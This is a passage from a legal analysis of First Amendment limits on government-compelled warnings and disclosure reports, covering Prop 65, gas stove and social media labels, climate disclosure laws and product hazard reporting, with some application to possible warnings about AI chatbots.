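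The state's best reply was that sellers have to warn only about foods above the one-in-100,000 threshold, so warnings appear only where there is a risk. But calculating how many people will get cancer presumably requires assuming that acrylamide causes cancer in people, which was the disputed point. Agreement among three agencies that acrylamide was a hazard also helped the state less than one might expect, because the warning implied a risk from food.

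The judge added that a state doesn't need complete scientific consensus, or a warning that describes the whole debate. That leaves a wide range of possible standards between a single finding and unanimity. The Ninth Circuit used the phrase "strong scientific consensus" in the glyphosate case, but neither decision explains how strong that consensus has to be.

### When the science is settled but the format is not

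San Francisco's warning about sugary drinks failed for a different reason. San Francisco required some advertisements to carry a statement, attributed to the city, that drinking beverages with added sugar contributes to obesity, diabetes and tooth decay. Eleven Ninth Circuit judges heard the challenge in *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco* (2019), and the lead opinion applied *Zauderer* without deciding whether the statement was factual and uncontroversial. The warning had to fill at least 20 percent of the advertisement, inside a rectangular border, and the court held that this was too much. When the Ninth Circuit described this ruling in the Berkeley case, it said San Francisco hadn't shown that the warning would not "drown out" the advertiser's own message.

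Berkeley's retailers, by contrast, could comply by putting up one poster the size of an ordinary sheet of paper. A state can fairly easily avoid the problem with the sugary-drinks warning by making its own warning smaller, but the glyphosate and acrylamide warnings would have failed in court even if their size had been changed.

Courts have reviewed warnings about cigarettes, whose danger hardly anyone disputes. In 2009 Congress ordered tobacco companies to put larger warnings with color pictures on the top half of the front and back of cigarette packs. The Sixth Circuit upheld the basic requirement in 2012, in a case brought before the FDA had chosen the pictures. The FDA first chose nine images, including diseased lungs and a man exhaling smoke through a hole in his throat, and added the number of a quit-smoking hotline.

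Later in 2012, the D.C. Circuit rejected these images by two votes to one in *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. FDA*. The majority thought the images were meant to provoke emotion and push people to quit, rather than give them facts. It applied intermediate scrutiny and ruled against the FDA because the agency couldn't show that the warnings would reduce smoking. The FDA's own estimate of the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. In a 2014 case about meat labels, the full court rejected this ruling's narrow reading of *Zauderer*.

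The FDA tried again in 2020 with eleven warnings that paired more specific statements about disease with realistic illustrations. It also changed its stated aim from getting people to quit to improving their understanding of the risks, which made the rule easier to defend. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit upheld the warnings against the free-speech challenge under *Zauderer*. The court reasoned that a picture can be factual even if it upsets viewers. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November.

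The companies still won a delay in January 2025, when the trial judge in Texas postponed the rule because the FDA had probably exceeded its authority under the 2009 law, which listed nine warnings, while the rule required eleven. That decision did not turn on compelled speech. On that question, the Fifth Circuit allowed an alarming picture covering half a pack of cigarettes, while the Ninth Circuit rejected a few lines of text about weedkiller that included the opposing view. Most of that difference is due to the state of the evidence about each product's risks.

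### Gas stoves and social media

The most recent decisions go further against the states. In June 2025 Colorado's governor signed a law on gas stoves. Colorado Politics' *Federal judge dismisses claim against Colorado health department leaders over gas stove* (2025) quotes the text that retailers had to put on a yellow label: "UNDERSTAND THE AIR QUALITY IMPLICATIONS OF HAVING AN INDOOR GAS STOVE". The label also had to link to a state web page about the health effects.

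Although the label doesn't say that gas stoves harm anyone, a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against Colorado's labeling law on December 19, 2025. Judge Crews wrote that the accuracy of the information was "subject to substantial disagreement within the scientific community", as quoted by KUNC (2025), a public radio station. He also used the language of strict scrutiny, finding that the law was not narrowly tailored or the least restrictive way to inform consumers, according to Colorado Politics' *Federal court issues injunction on Colorado gas stove labels law* (2025).

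If the judge was right, a state can't avoid the problem by keeping the label neutral and moving the disputed claims to a linked page. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with Berkeley's notice, which also referred buyers elsewhere, to their phone manuals. One difference is that the manuals came from the manufacturers, whereas Colorado's health department wrote the page about stoves. According to CPR News (2026), no other state had a labeling law for gas stoves in January 2026, although California's legislature had passed a bill that the governor vetoed.

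Colorado also passed a law requiring platforms to show a minor information about the health effects of social media every 30 minutes, once the minor had used the platform for an hour in a day or was using it late at night. Judge Martínez blocked the requirement in November 2025. In his view, a platform gets heightened protection "where it is engaged in expressive activity", as traditional media do (KUNC, 2025). According to *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech* (Calvert, 2026), he treated the warnings as noncommercial speech. *Zauderer* therefore didn't apply, and the law would probably fail strict scrutiny.

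Colorado's appeal was pending before the Tenth Circuit in August 2026. The state described the notices as "factual, research-based information" about the companies' own products (MediaPost, *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings*, 2026). Forty-three states and the District of Columbia support Colorado and argue that the law should survive even strict scrutiny (Curley, *States, DC Urge 10th Circ. To OK Colo. Social Media Law*, 2026). The Center for Democracy & Technology and other digital rights groups oppose the law, and their brief called the message "neither factual nor uncontroversial" (quoted in MediaPost, *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law*, 2026).

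The Tenth Circuit's decision could influence several other cases, all brought by NetChoice, the trade association that sued Colorado:

- Minnesota's law covers adults as well as minors, and users have to acknowledge the warning before they can go on. The law was on hold in July 2026, as Hoggard (2026), in *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*, reported, and in August the state was still asking the judge to reject the challenge.
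- In California, NetChoice asked a federal court in October 2026 to strike down a requirement for mental health warnings that had not yet taken effect, according to Grande (2026), in *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*.
- In New York, it filed a similar lawsuit on November 13, which Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, announced on the association's behalf.

If a court treated a chatbot as Judge Martínez treated social media, rather than as an ordinary product, a state would have to meet strict scrutiny before the court considered whether its warning was accurate. The comparison with social media is weaker for warnings about a chatbot's performance, such as how often it gives wrong medical answers, than for warnings about the effects of reading what it writes.

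### Would attribution or a right of reply save a warning?

A legislature may not be able to solve the problem by attributing a disputed claim to a scientific body. Attribution makes the warning easier to verify, but courts still blocked the warnings about glyphosate and acrylamide. Sellers usually object that a warning will make customers believe something the sellers consider false, and citing a respected agency may strengthen that belief.

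Attributing the warning to the government answers a different objection, that customers will think the seller agrees with it. Berkeley's notice carried the city's name and logo. California's original acrylamide warning also named the government, though less directly, by saying what was known "to the State of California", and it still failed in court. In the Minnesota case, NetChoice (2026) complains that platforms can't add to the warning "even if only to clarify that the message is the State's". A state would be wise to allow that clarification, though it probably wouldn't be enough on its own to save a warning.

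Retailers' freedom to respond to the notice helped Berkeley more. It made the notice less likely to crowd out the retailer's message and weakened the claim that retailers had no way to correct a false impression. CTIA answered that having to carry the notice pressured retailers to respond, which burdens speech under the Supreme Court's decision about the utility's billing envelopes. The court rejected this argument because no retailer had shown such pressure. An AI company required to carry a warning about catastrophic harm might find the pressure easier to show, since few companies would leave such a warning unanswered.

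Proposition 65 also gave sellers some freedom, because the state's suggested warnings were optional. A seller could write its own, but then it might have to persuade a court that its wording was "clear and reasonable". In practice, only the suggested text protected sellers from lawsuits, so the right to reply in their own words was of little use. Between the start of the acrylamide case and the Chamber's request for final judgment, private parties and officials issued 686 notices of violation over the chemical.

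The difference between a hazard and a risk is probably the most useful part of these cases for an AI law. Suppose an independent laboratory gave the imaginary chatbot its score of 62 on the virus questions, and a state required the sign-up page to say, "WARNING: An independent laboratory has found that this chatbot can answer questions about dangerous viruses." The statement would be true, but a customer would take it to mean that the chatbot makes a deadly outbreak more likely, which the test doesn't establish. If experts disagreed about the risk, a court that followed the glyphosate decision would have good reason to block the warning.

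Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators not to make businesses adopt the government's framing of contested issues. Following that advice, the state could instead drop the word "warning" and require the company to publish the score with its other test results and describe the method, while letting it add any explanation it wanted. The company could still argue that publishing the score implies a danger, but much less plausibly, because the score would be listed among other results without a statement that people should worry about it.

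## When does a required report become a compelled opinion?

A legislature can require a company to study a problem and report what it finds, instead of writing a warning for the company to display. The company then chooses most of the words, so it has less reason to complain that the state has put its own message on the product. But the company may have to form and report an opinion it would never otherwise have formed, on a subject where any answer will anger some of its customers. Since 2014, federal appeals courts have blocked parts of several such reporting requirements, usually leaving other parts of the same law in place.

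### Conflict minerals

Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) have financed themselves partly from mines that produce tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. In 2010 Congress ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make listed companies trace these minerals. Under the SEC's 2012 rule, a company that needed any of the four for its products had to make a reasonable inquiry into their origin. If it had reason to believe they might have come from the DRC or a neighboring country, it had to investigate its supply chain, file a report with the SEC and post it on its website. The report had to give the country of origin and the processing facilities, if known, and describe the company's efforts to find the mine. The SEC estimated that companies would spend $3 billion to $4 billion on initial compliance.

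The company also had to list any products that had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". Congress had defined "DRC conflict free" to mean that a product contained no minerals that directly or indirectly financed or benefited armed groups in the region. After a transition period, even a company that had searched in good faith but couldn't trace its tin would have had to describe its products this way.

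The National Association of Manufacturers sued, objecting on free-speech grounds only to the phrase, not to the tracing or the rest of the report. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the manufacturers in 2014, and Judge Randolph wrote that the statute made a company "confess blood on its hands". The full court then read *Zauderer* more broadly in the meat-labeling case, so the panel reconsidered. It reached the same result by two votes to one in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015).

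The majority held that the lenient *Zauderer* test covers only advertising and labels at the point of sale, and a report to the SEC is neither. It also thought the SEC had only speculated that the phrase would reduce violence in the Congo. It didn't consider the phrase purely factual and uncontroversial, even though the statute defined it, because it expressed a moral view of the company's part in a war. If a definition were enough, the majority reasoned, the government could define "fair trade" or "environmentally sustainable" and make companies state that their goods didn't meet the definition.

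Judge Srinivasan dissented, arguing that the phrase had a precise meaning, that investors would read it in a report that explained that meaning, and that the company could add whatever it liked. His argument is probably right about investors who read the whole report. It is less convincing about everyone else, because a newspaper could print "not conflict free" next to a company's name and leave out the definition.

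In its 2014 opinion, the court had suggested two ways to get the same information to the public. Companies could describe their products in their own language, or the SEC could use their reports to compile its own list of products tied to the conflict. The SEC's staff soon told companies to keep filing their reports without the phrase. The public therefore lost very little information because of the decision, since readers could still see which countries and smelters a company had found.

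### Content moderation

California's AB 587, enacted in 2022, made large social media companies report to the state twice a year on how they moderate content. Gazetteer SF's *X court win guts California's modest attempt to curb hate speech, disinformation* lists the categories the reports had to address, including hate speech, racism, disinformation, extremism, harassment and foreign political interference. A company had to say whether its terms of service defined each category and, if so, provide the definition. It also had to describe its policies on the categories and report how many posts it had flagged and removed under them. The state would publish the reports.

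X, Elon Musk's platform, sued. California replied that the law required only facts about existing practices. It argued that a platform didn't need a policy on hate speech and, if its terms of service didn't define the phrase, could say so. The trial judge agreed and applied *Zauderer*, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in September 2024. The court held that the reports "likely compel non-commercial speech", as quoted in Communications Daily's *9th Circuit Deals Setback to Calif. Social Media Transparency Law* (2024), and would probably fail strict scrutiny.

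People often disagree about whether a post is disinformation or extremism, so a platform that sorts posts into those categories has to take a position. Suppose a platform reports that it removed 40,000 pieces of disinformation about an election. Another platform with the same posts and the same removals might honestly report 5,000, because it defines disinformation more narrowly. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Smith wrote for a unanimous panel that the law at issue made companies restate their practices in language the state had chosen, and so reveal their views on controversial subjects.

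The panel suggested that California could have required less, such as having a company disclose whether it moderates certain categories without defining them, or publish a sample of removed posts without giving its reasons. The court blocked only the reports on the categories and told the trial court to consider the other provisions X had challenged. In February 2025 California settled with X and agreed not to enforce the category report requirement, but platforms still have to post their terms of service.

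It is unclear how much the sample of posts would protect a platform, since readers would infer the platform's opinions from it, perhaps wrongly. But the platform would not have to call anyone's post racist.

### Harm to children

The same three judges heard both X's case and *NetChoice v. Bonta* on July 17, 2024, and Judge Smith wrote both opinions. Much of the Ninth Circuit's law on compelled reports therefore comes from one panel's decisions that summer.

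California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required a business to write an assessment before it offered a new online service or feature that children were likely to use. The business had to consider whether the design could harm children, including by exposing them to harmful or potentially harmful content. If it found risks, it had to make a timed plan to reduce them before any child used the service or feature. The state's attorney general could demand the assessment, which was otherwise confidential.

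Keeping the reports confidential did not save California's requirement. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny because the state had made businesses decide which content was harmful to children and then act on it, which came close to enlisting them as censors. The court thought California could instead have encouraged companies to offer content filters, taught parents and children to use them, and enforced existing criminal laws. It threw out most of the trial judge's order against the act but kept the part that blocked this requirement, Legal Newsline reports.

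In its 2024 opinion, the Ninth Circuit also said that a law requiring businesses to measure certain risks of their services and report them to the government might not create a problem. It objected to this law because the law asked about the risk that children would see speech the state disfavored, and it did not treat prediction itself as the fault. An assessment of whether a new feature could reveal a child's location to strangers would also be a prediction that could turn out wrong, but it wouldn't require an opinion about anyone's speech.

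### California's climate laws

On October 7, 2023, California became the first state to require large companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions and their financial risks from climate change. SB 253, the emissions law, applies to companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. SB 261, the risk law, has a threshold of $500 million. Both laws cover private companies as well as publicly traded ones. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives the court's estimates of about 1,971 companies covered by SB 253 and 2,675 by SB 261.

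SB 253 uses three standard categories of emissions. For a chain of bakeries, Scope 1 covers emissions from burning gas in its own ovens, and Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, from the fertilizer used to grow the wheat to the electricity customers use to toast the bread.

SB 261 required covered companies to post a report on their websites every two years describing their climate-related financial risks and what they were doing about them. According to Mondaq's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the report had to follow the framework of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, a set of recommendations on governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. One of those recommendations is that a company describe how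 its strategy would hold up under different climate scenarios, including one in which warming stays at or below two degrees Celsius. The bakery chain might have to predict the price of wheat after a series of droughts, guess whether Congress will tax carbon, and explain how both should affect its plans.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in January 2024. The Chamber said in a press release, quoted in Mondaq's *The Chamber Sues California Over Climate Legislation*, that the laws forced businesses "to engage in subjective speech".

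In August 2025, Judge Otis Wright, a federal trial judge in Los Angeles, refused to preliminarily enjoin SB 253 and SB 261. He considered both laws regulations of commercial speech. He applied *Zauderer* to SB 253 because he considered emissions data purely factual and uncontroversial. He thought the risk reports required by SB 261 were subjective and predictive, so he applied intermediate scrutiny to that law instead, but concluded that it would probably pass. He did not treat either law like a federal securities rule, because both also apply to private companies.

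The Ninth Circuit put SB 261 on hold in November 2025 while it considered the appeal, but left SB 253 in force. The business groups then withdrew an emergency application to the Supreme Court, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*. Mondaq's *What's Next For SB 253 And SB 261?* reports that at the argument in January 2026, the judges asked the business groups how a law that only required data could be political, and asked California how the narrative reports under SB 261 could avoid being political.

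The court decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* 2–1 on November 9, 2026. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's majority opinion let California collect Scope 1 and Scope 2 figures but held that the Scope 3 requirement and all of SB 261 probably violate the First Amendment. The appeal concerned only a preliminary injunction.

### Emissions from the company's own operations

The majority treated Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports as commercial speech because they give facts about the company's own operations and matter to its investors and lenders. The court wrote that an emissions figure works "like product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may signal a greater risk of poor returns. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes this passage and another in which the court stressed that no company has to "assign moral significance to its emissions".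 That distinguishes SB 253 from the conflict-minerals phrase. The bakery chain reports tons of carbon dioxide and can say in the same report that it thinks the figure should be private.

The court didn't decide whether *Zauderer* applied, because it found that the requirements would probably pass intermediate scrutiny anyway. It accepted two of the state's interests as substantial and adequately supported: giving investors information that companies have but investors don't, and reducing emissions. On emissions, it credited studies that found cuts of roughly 7 to 8 percent where companies had to report Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions. A court had struck down the first set of pictorial cigarette warnings for lack of such evidence.

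An opponent of the law could use the same studies to argue that if publishing a number makes companies pollute less, the state is using speech to change their conduct. But California could also limit pollution directly, and in *Central Hudson* the Supreme Court accepted saving energy as a reason to regulate commercial speech. The argument would be stronger if a state used disclosure to change something it had no power to regulate.

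California had also said that it wanted to prevent misleading claims about the environment. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* lists this among the interests the court accepted, but Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court rejected it for lack of evidence. According to the Morrison Foerster account, the court found that California hadn't shown that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people, and that lobbying against climate laws while using green branding isn't inherently misleading. This account is more detailed and probably right. If so, the court left Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting in place without relying on the state's interest in preventing deception. It applied intermediate scrutiny, however, so the ruling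 doesn't settle how far *Zauderer* extends.

### Emissions from suppliers and customers

The Scope 3 reporting requirement failed because it covers emissions that other parties produce. The majority held that reports on "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain" are too loosely connected to the company's own operations and its dealings with investors to count as commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny.

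California had trouble at that point partly because suppliers and customers hold the Scope 3 data, so a company would have to collect it from them or estimate it from industry averages. The court thought neither method was accurate enough to justify the duty to report. It also found the link to investment decisions "too attenuated", and California had offered no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

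The objection about accuracy is serious. Suppose the bakery chain spends $10 million on flour and estimates emissions at an industry average of 0.8 kilograms of carbon dioxide per dollar. It reports 8,000 metric tons, whether its mill is clean or dirty. If it switches to a cleaner mill that charges 10 percent more, its reported emissions will rise to 8,800 tons even though its actual emissions have fallen. Investors could learn something from figures based on suppliers' actual data, but a small farm may not have any.

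Leaving out Scope 3 has a drawback too. If the chain closed its ovens and bought finished bread from another company, its Scope 1 emissions would fall sharply, even though the same bread would still be baked elsewhere. For many companies Scope 3 is by far the largest category, so a report without it can give a poor idea of how exposed the business would be to a carbon tax.

The line between a company's own emissions and other people's is also less clear than it sounds. Scope 2 emissions come from a power station. At the argument, the Chamber said that Scope 2 and Scope 3 both force companies to report other companies' emissions as their own, but the court agreed only about Scope 3. The court can defend the distinction because a bakery uses electricity in its own operations and the electricity supplier knows how much the bakery bought. But that is a difference of degree, since the bakery uses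 flour just as directly, and the emissions from producing flour fall under Scope 3.

The business groups argued that California could estimate emissions itself instead of making companies report them. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny to the Scope 1 and Scope 2 duties and rejected this argument. It applied strict scrutiny to Scope 3 and counted state estimates and voluntary reporting as reasons to block it. Much of the result came from the choice of test, since a state estimate of emissions from a bakery's suppliers would hardly be more accurate than the bakery's own.

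### Climate risk and strategy

SB 261 failed because of the kind of statement it required. According to the passages WilmerHale quotes, the majority thought the law compelled "subjective ideological assessments" and made companies answer "a speculative and contested policy question". The objection to Scope 3 doesn't apply here, because a flood that would ruin the bakery chain's main warehouse plainly concerns the chain's own operations.

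As Morrison Foerster describes this reasoning, companies had to predict uncertain matters such as future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations. They also had to judge how climate change should influence their business models and planning, within a framework the state had chosen. The majority concluded that the reports went beyond economic information connected to a transaction, so it applied strict scrutiny. SB 261 failed that test because California could have encouraged voluntary reports, or regulated emissions directly if it wanted less pollution.

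California's best argument was an analogy its lawyer offered in January. A company can tell investors that the war in Ukraine threatens its supply chain without commenting on the war. Similarly, a bakery can say that drought may raise the price of wheat without saying who caused the drought or what anyone should do about it. The state added that most California companies already published climate information, though in inconsistent forms that nobody could verify.

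That answers the charge of ideology fairly well for physical risks to a particular business, but less well for a question about strategy. A company that thinks a two-degree scenario is a political fantasy would still have to discuss its plans under that scenario, and a reader might take its answer as agreement that the scenario deserves attention. California could probably have kept much of the useful information by asking narrower questions. A duty to report how much a company lost to floods last year, or how many of its buildings stand on flood plains, would be much more like the duty to report Scope 1 emissions.

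It is unclear whether the court would have ruled against SB 261 if the predictions it required had not been politically controversial. Accounts of the opinion cite both the prediction and the controversy, and in *NetChoice v. Bonta* the same court had left room for required reports on some risks. A forecast of how often a new type of oven will catch fire is uncertain but unlikely to be politically controversial. If uncertainty alone makes a report noncommercial, that forecast would face strict scrutiny, which seems hard to justify when it matters so much to buyers. If the report must also involve a political controversy, the ruling threatens far fewer laws.

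The majority also considered subjectivity at an earlier step. Judge Wright had classified the risk reports as commercial speech because investors use them, then applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the lenient test because they weren't purely factual. The Ninth Circuit treated their subjective content as a reason not to classify them as commercial speech, which subjected SB 261 to strict scrutiny. This is the most doubtful part of the decision. A bank deciding whether to lend money for a warehouse would often care more about the chance of a flood than about last year's emissions, yet the majority held that only the emissions were sufficiently connected to that kind of transaction.

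### The dissent and the next steps

Judge Mark Bennett, who had sat on both panels in the summer of 2024, would have blocked all of SB 253 as well. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, he reasoned that a company's emissions figures don't become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful.

His worry resembles Judge Kavanaugh's in the meat-labeling case, that an audience's curiosity could justify compelling disclosure of almost any fact. The majority partly addressed this by requiring that the information be factual, concern the company's own operations, and have some bearing on investment. But some awkward facts would still qualify, such as how many employees belong to a union. *Zauderer*'s requirement that a disclosure be uncontroversial might exclude some of them, but the majority didn't decide whether that test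 applied.

SB 253's future now depends partly on severability, which is whether the rest of a law can stand when a court removes one part. The Ninth Circuit sent that question back to the trial court. If Scope 3 can't be separated from the rest of the law, California will probably have to stop enforcing the Scope 1 and Scope 2 duties too, even though they passed on their own merits.

California's courts usually ask whether the remaining text makes sense without the invalid part, whether it can work independently, and whether the legislature would have wanted it on its own. SB 253 appears likely to meet all three tests. It has a severability clause, and the legislature scheduled Scope 3 reporting to start a year after Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting, so the law was always going to operate without Scope 3 for the first year. The first Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports were due on November 10, the day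 after the decision.

Either side had until November 23 to ask the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, unless the court extended the deadline. The Dispute Index's page on the case, updated that morning, listed no petition. The losing side could also ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. National Law Review (2026) advises companies to watch for further appeals before spending heavily to prepare Scope 3 or SB 261 reports.

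### Reasons for buying back shares

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had been much more willing to accept a requirement that companies explain their decisions. When a company buys back its own shares, fewer remain in circulation and each represents a larger part of the profits. Critics suspect that executives sometimes time these purchases to raise the share price or to reach a target that triggers their bonuses. In May 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose their purchases day by day and to state their objectives or rationales for the buybacks and how they decided on the amount.

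The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that requiring companies to explain why they buy back their own shares was compelled speech. In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), the Fifth Circuit applied *Zauderer* and rejected that argument. The court regarded a company's reasons as factual and uncontroversial information that would help investors judge whether a buyback served them or the executives.

The companies still won the case, because the court held that the SEC had not responded properly to comments about the rule's costs and benefits. The court gave the SEC 30 days to fix the problem and struck down the rule in December 2023 when the agency didn't. The ruling on speech remains a precedent in the Fifth Circuit, although no company ever had to file a report under the rule.

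There is some sense in calling a reason a fact, because a company can misstate it. If a company bought shares to support its chief executive's bonus but says it bought them because it thought they were cheap, it has lied, and its emails might prove it. In that respect, a reason for a past decision is closer to a record than to a forecast. But nine board members may have had nine different reasons, and a lawyer may have written the official explanation afterwards, so the company may have to construct a reason rather than look one up.

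Less than three months later, in *Book People v. Wong* (2024), the same court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a Texas law that required booksellers to rate the sexual content of books they sold to public schools. The ratings depended partly on community standards, and a state agency could overrule them. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that weighing so many factors was nothing like disclosing a fact. Booksellers would have had to judge other people's books by a contested standard, whereas the buyback rule required companies to report only on their own decisions.

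### What can reconcile the rulings?

The outcomes look more orderly when each required statement stands alone, since several of these laws mixed very different demands.

| Required content | Whose conduct? | Contested moral or political standard? | Result of the free-speech challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of minerals | Suppliers' | No | None brought |
| "Not found to be DRC conflict free" | Suppliers', and the company's link to it | Yes | Struck down |
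| Moderation of hate speech, disinformation and similar content | Company's and users' | Yes | Blocked |
| Risk that children see harmful content | Company's and users' | Yes | Blocked |
| Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions | Mostly the company's | No | Allowed for now |
| Scope 3 emissions | Other people's | No | Probably unconstitutional |
| Climate risk and strategy | Company's | Yes, according to the majority | Probably unconstitutional |
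| Reasons for share buybacks | Company's | No | Allowed |
| Sexual-content ratings of books | Authors' | Yes | Blocked |

The third column explains most of the results. Companies won when they had to apply a standard that people dispute on moral or political grounds, whether the state supplied the phrase, as with conflict minerals, or left them to write pages of their own. This also fits the Ninth Circuit's decision to let Oregon require drug companies to give reasons for price increases. A company can do that by citing its costs and competitors, without taking a side in a public controversy.

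A reporting requirement on a controversial subject can survive if the required statement is neutral. Climate change is controversial, but Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting requirements survived. Buybacks are political too, and Congress began taxing them in 2023, yet the Fifth Circuit did not consider a company's reasons for a buyback controversial. It mattered more whether the company could comply without taking part in the debate.

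Whether a statement concerns the past or the future is a less useful test. Courts blocked SB 261, which was largely about the future, but they also blocked required disclosure of moderated-post counts and Scope 3 figures, which were about the past.

The third column can't explain Scope 3. The majority reasoned that the conduct belongs to third parties, but that reasoning would also cast doubt on disclosures that courts have accepted. For example, the D.C. Circuit upheld meat labels that state where the animal was born, which a meatpacker learns from a rancher. One could reply that the label describes the animal in the package, while Scope 3 adds up the emissions of thousands of businesses and customers, including those from using the product. That distinction is reasonable, but it would allow a law requiring a company to report the emissions from making one particular loaf of bread, which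 the Ninth Circuit may not have meant to allow.

Differences between the laws explain only some of the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit held in 2015 that *Zauderer* doesn't cover reports to the SEC, because they are neither advertisements nor labels. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit applied *Zauderer* to a report to the SEC. Those positions conflict whether a report concerns minerals or shares, so a company that files one report for the whole country could get different answers depending on where it sues.

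Courts also disagree about whether a company's reasons for its actions are facts or opinions. The Fifth Circuit treats a company's reasons for a buyback as facts, while the New York trial judge in the social media case distinguished a platform's reasons from its policies. They probably differ because a moderation policy concerns speech and a buyback doesn't. A legislature that requires a company to explain a decision therefore can't be sure whether a court will treat the explanation as fact or opinion.

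## How do other product laws obtain reports of uncertain hazards?

The Ninth Circuit blocked California's climate-risk reports partly because they required predictions, but for more than fifty years American companies have had to report hazards they weren't sure about. These duties cover toys, cars, medicines and shares, and they show how legislators can get early information without making a company declare its own product dangerous. Companies have rarely challenged them on free-speech grounds, so their long survival doesn't prove that they are constitutional.

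### Consumer products

Suppose a company that sells kettles receives three emails saying that the handle came loose while the customer was pouring, though nobody was burned. The company has to decide whether to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency responsible for household goods. The company must report a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, and any product that creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

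The company must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that such a defect exists. CPSC (1974) called the reporting rules unprecedented in the history of consumer protection when it announced this deadline. A company that is unsure can investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. After that, the agency presumes that the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found. Under current CPSC guidance, the duty applies even if no injury has occurred, and the staff's advice is "when in doubt, report".

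The emails are on record, but the company must judge whether a loose handle could create a substantial risk. The rule makes that judgment easier by basing it on the evidence the company has. The company doesn't have to estimate how many people will be burned, and under the regulations it should not wait for complete or accurate risk estimates before reporting. It must still use some judgment, and it can face civil or criminal penalties if it wrongly decides not to report.

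A narrower rule on choking requires even less judgment from companies. A company must report within 24 hours if it learns of an actual or alleged case in which a child choked on a small part of a toy and then died, suffered serious injury, stopped breathing for any length of time or needed medical treatment.

The regulations also let a company file a report without admitting that its product is hazardous, or while denying that it is. The kettle company can send the emails with a note explaining why it thinks the handles are safe. Manufacturers must also report certain lawsuits that they have settled or that a court has decided, and by law such a report isn't an admission of a defect, an unreasonable risk or any other liability.

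CPSC says it can publish what it receives in a hazard report only if it has filed a legal complaint about the product, reached a settlement over it or published a health or safety finding, or if the manufacturer consents. Many reports lead to no corrective action because the staff conclude that the defect doesn't create a substantial hazard, so publishing every report would alarm people about a lot of safe products. But because of confidentiality, someone about to buy the kettle can't find out about the three emails.

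### Vehicles

Congress extended early reporting to vehicles in 2000, after fatal crashes in which Firestone tires came apart, many on Ford Explorers. Ford had already replaced tires in some other countries. Under the rules, larger manufacturers send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) quarterly counts, sorted by component, of warranty claims, consumer complaints and reports from dealers and others in the field. They also report claims that a defect caused a death or injury.

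These rules mostly leave the forecasting to the government. If warranty claims about a car's brakes rise from 40 in one quarter to 400 in the next, the manufacturer only has to report the two numbers. NHTSA decides whether they suggest a defect. A separate duty does require the manufacturer to make its own judgment. It must notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a defect affects safety.

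The statute also bars NHTSA from using the early-warning rules to demand information that a manufacturer doesn't possess, a limit that California's Scope 3 requirement lacked.

In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems. The order covers a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so the company doesn't have to decide whether the system was to blame. The first version gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes, and a 2025 amendment extended this to five. NHTSA publishes much of the data, though a company can ask it to withhold some details, including the written account of the crash.

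Crash reports are facts, but they can mislead people about how risky a system is. Suppose two companies each report 50 crashes, but one company's cars drove 1 million miles with the system on and the other's drove 50 million. The first company's crash rate is 50 times as high. The order doesn't require companies to report their mileage, so readers can't calculate these rates from the published data.

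### Medicines

A drug company must report serious and unexpected adverse events to the FDA within 15 days. The regulations define an adverse event as one associated with the use of a drug, "whether or not considered drug related". If a patient has a stroke the day after taking a new headache pill, the company must report it even if the patient was 90 and had already had two strokes. The company need not admit that its drug caused the harm, and may deny it. This protection matters more for drug companies than for kettle makers because the FDA puts data from these reports in a public database.

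Labels for prescription drugs require more judgment. A company must add a warning about a clinically significant hazard as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association" with the drug, even if nobody has proved that the drug causes the harm. The threshold is lower for the label's list of adverse reactions, which requires only some basis to believe that there is a causal relationship. A company can usually strengthen a warning based on new information before the FDA approves the change.

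The label rule is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's glyphosate decision, which referred to a "strong scientific consensus". Reasonable evidence can fall well short of a consensus, and a company may disagree with the FDA about what the evidence shows. A court would probably uphold drug-label warnings anyway. The FDA reviews the evidence about the particular drug at the doses patients take, whereas California relied on an agency that had assessed whether glyphosate could cause cancer at some dose. The FDA must also approve the drug, including its label, before the company can sell it. In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court said it wasn't questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

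These differences support a warning about a specific drug much better than a warning about a general-purpose product that no agency has tested.

### Securities

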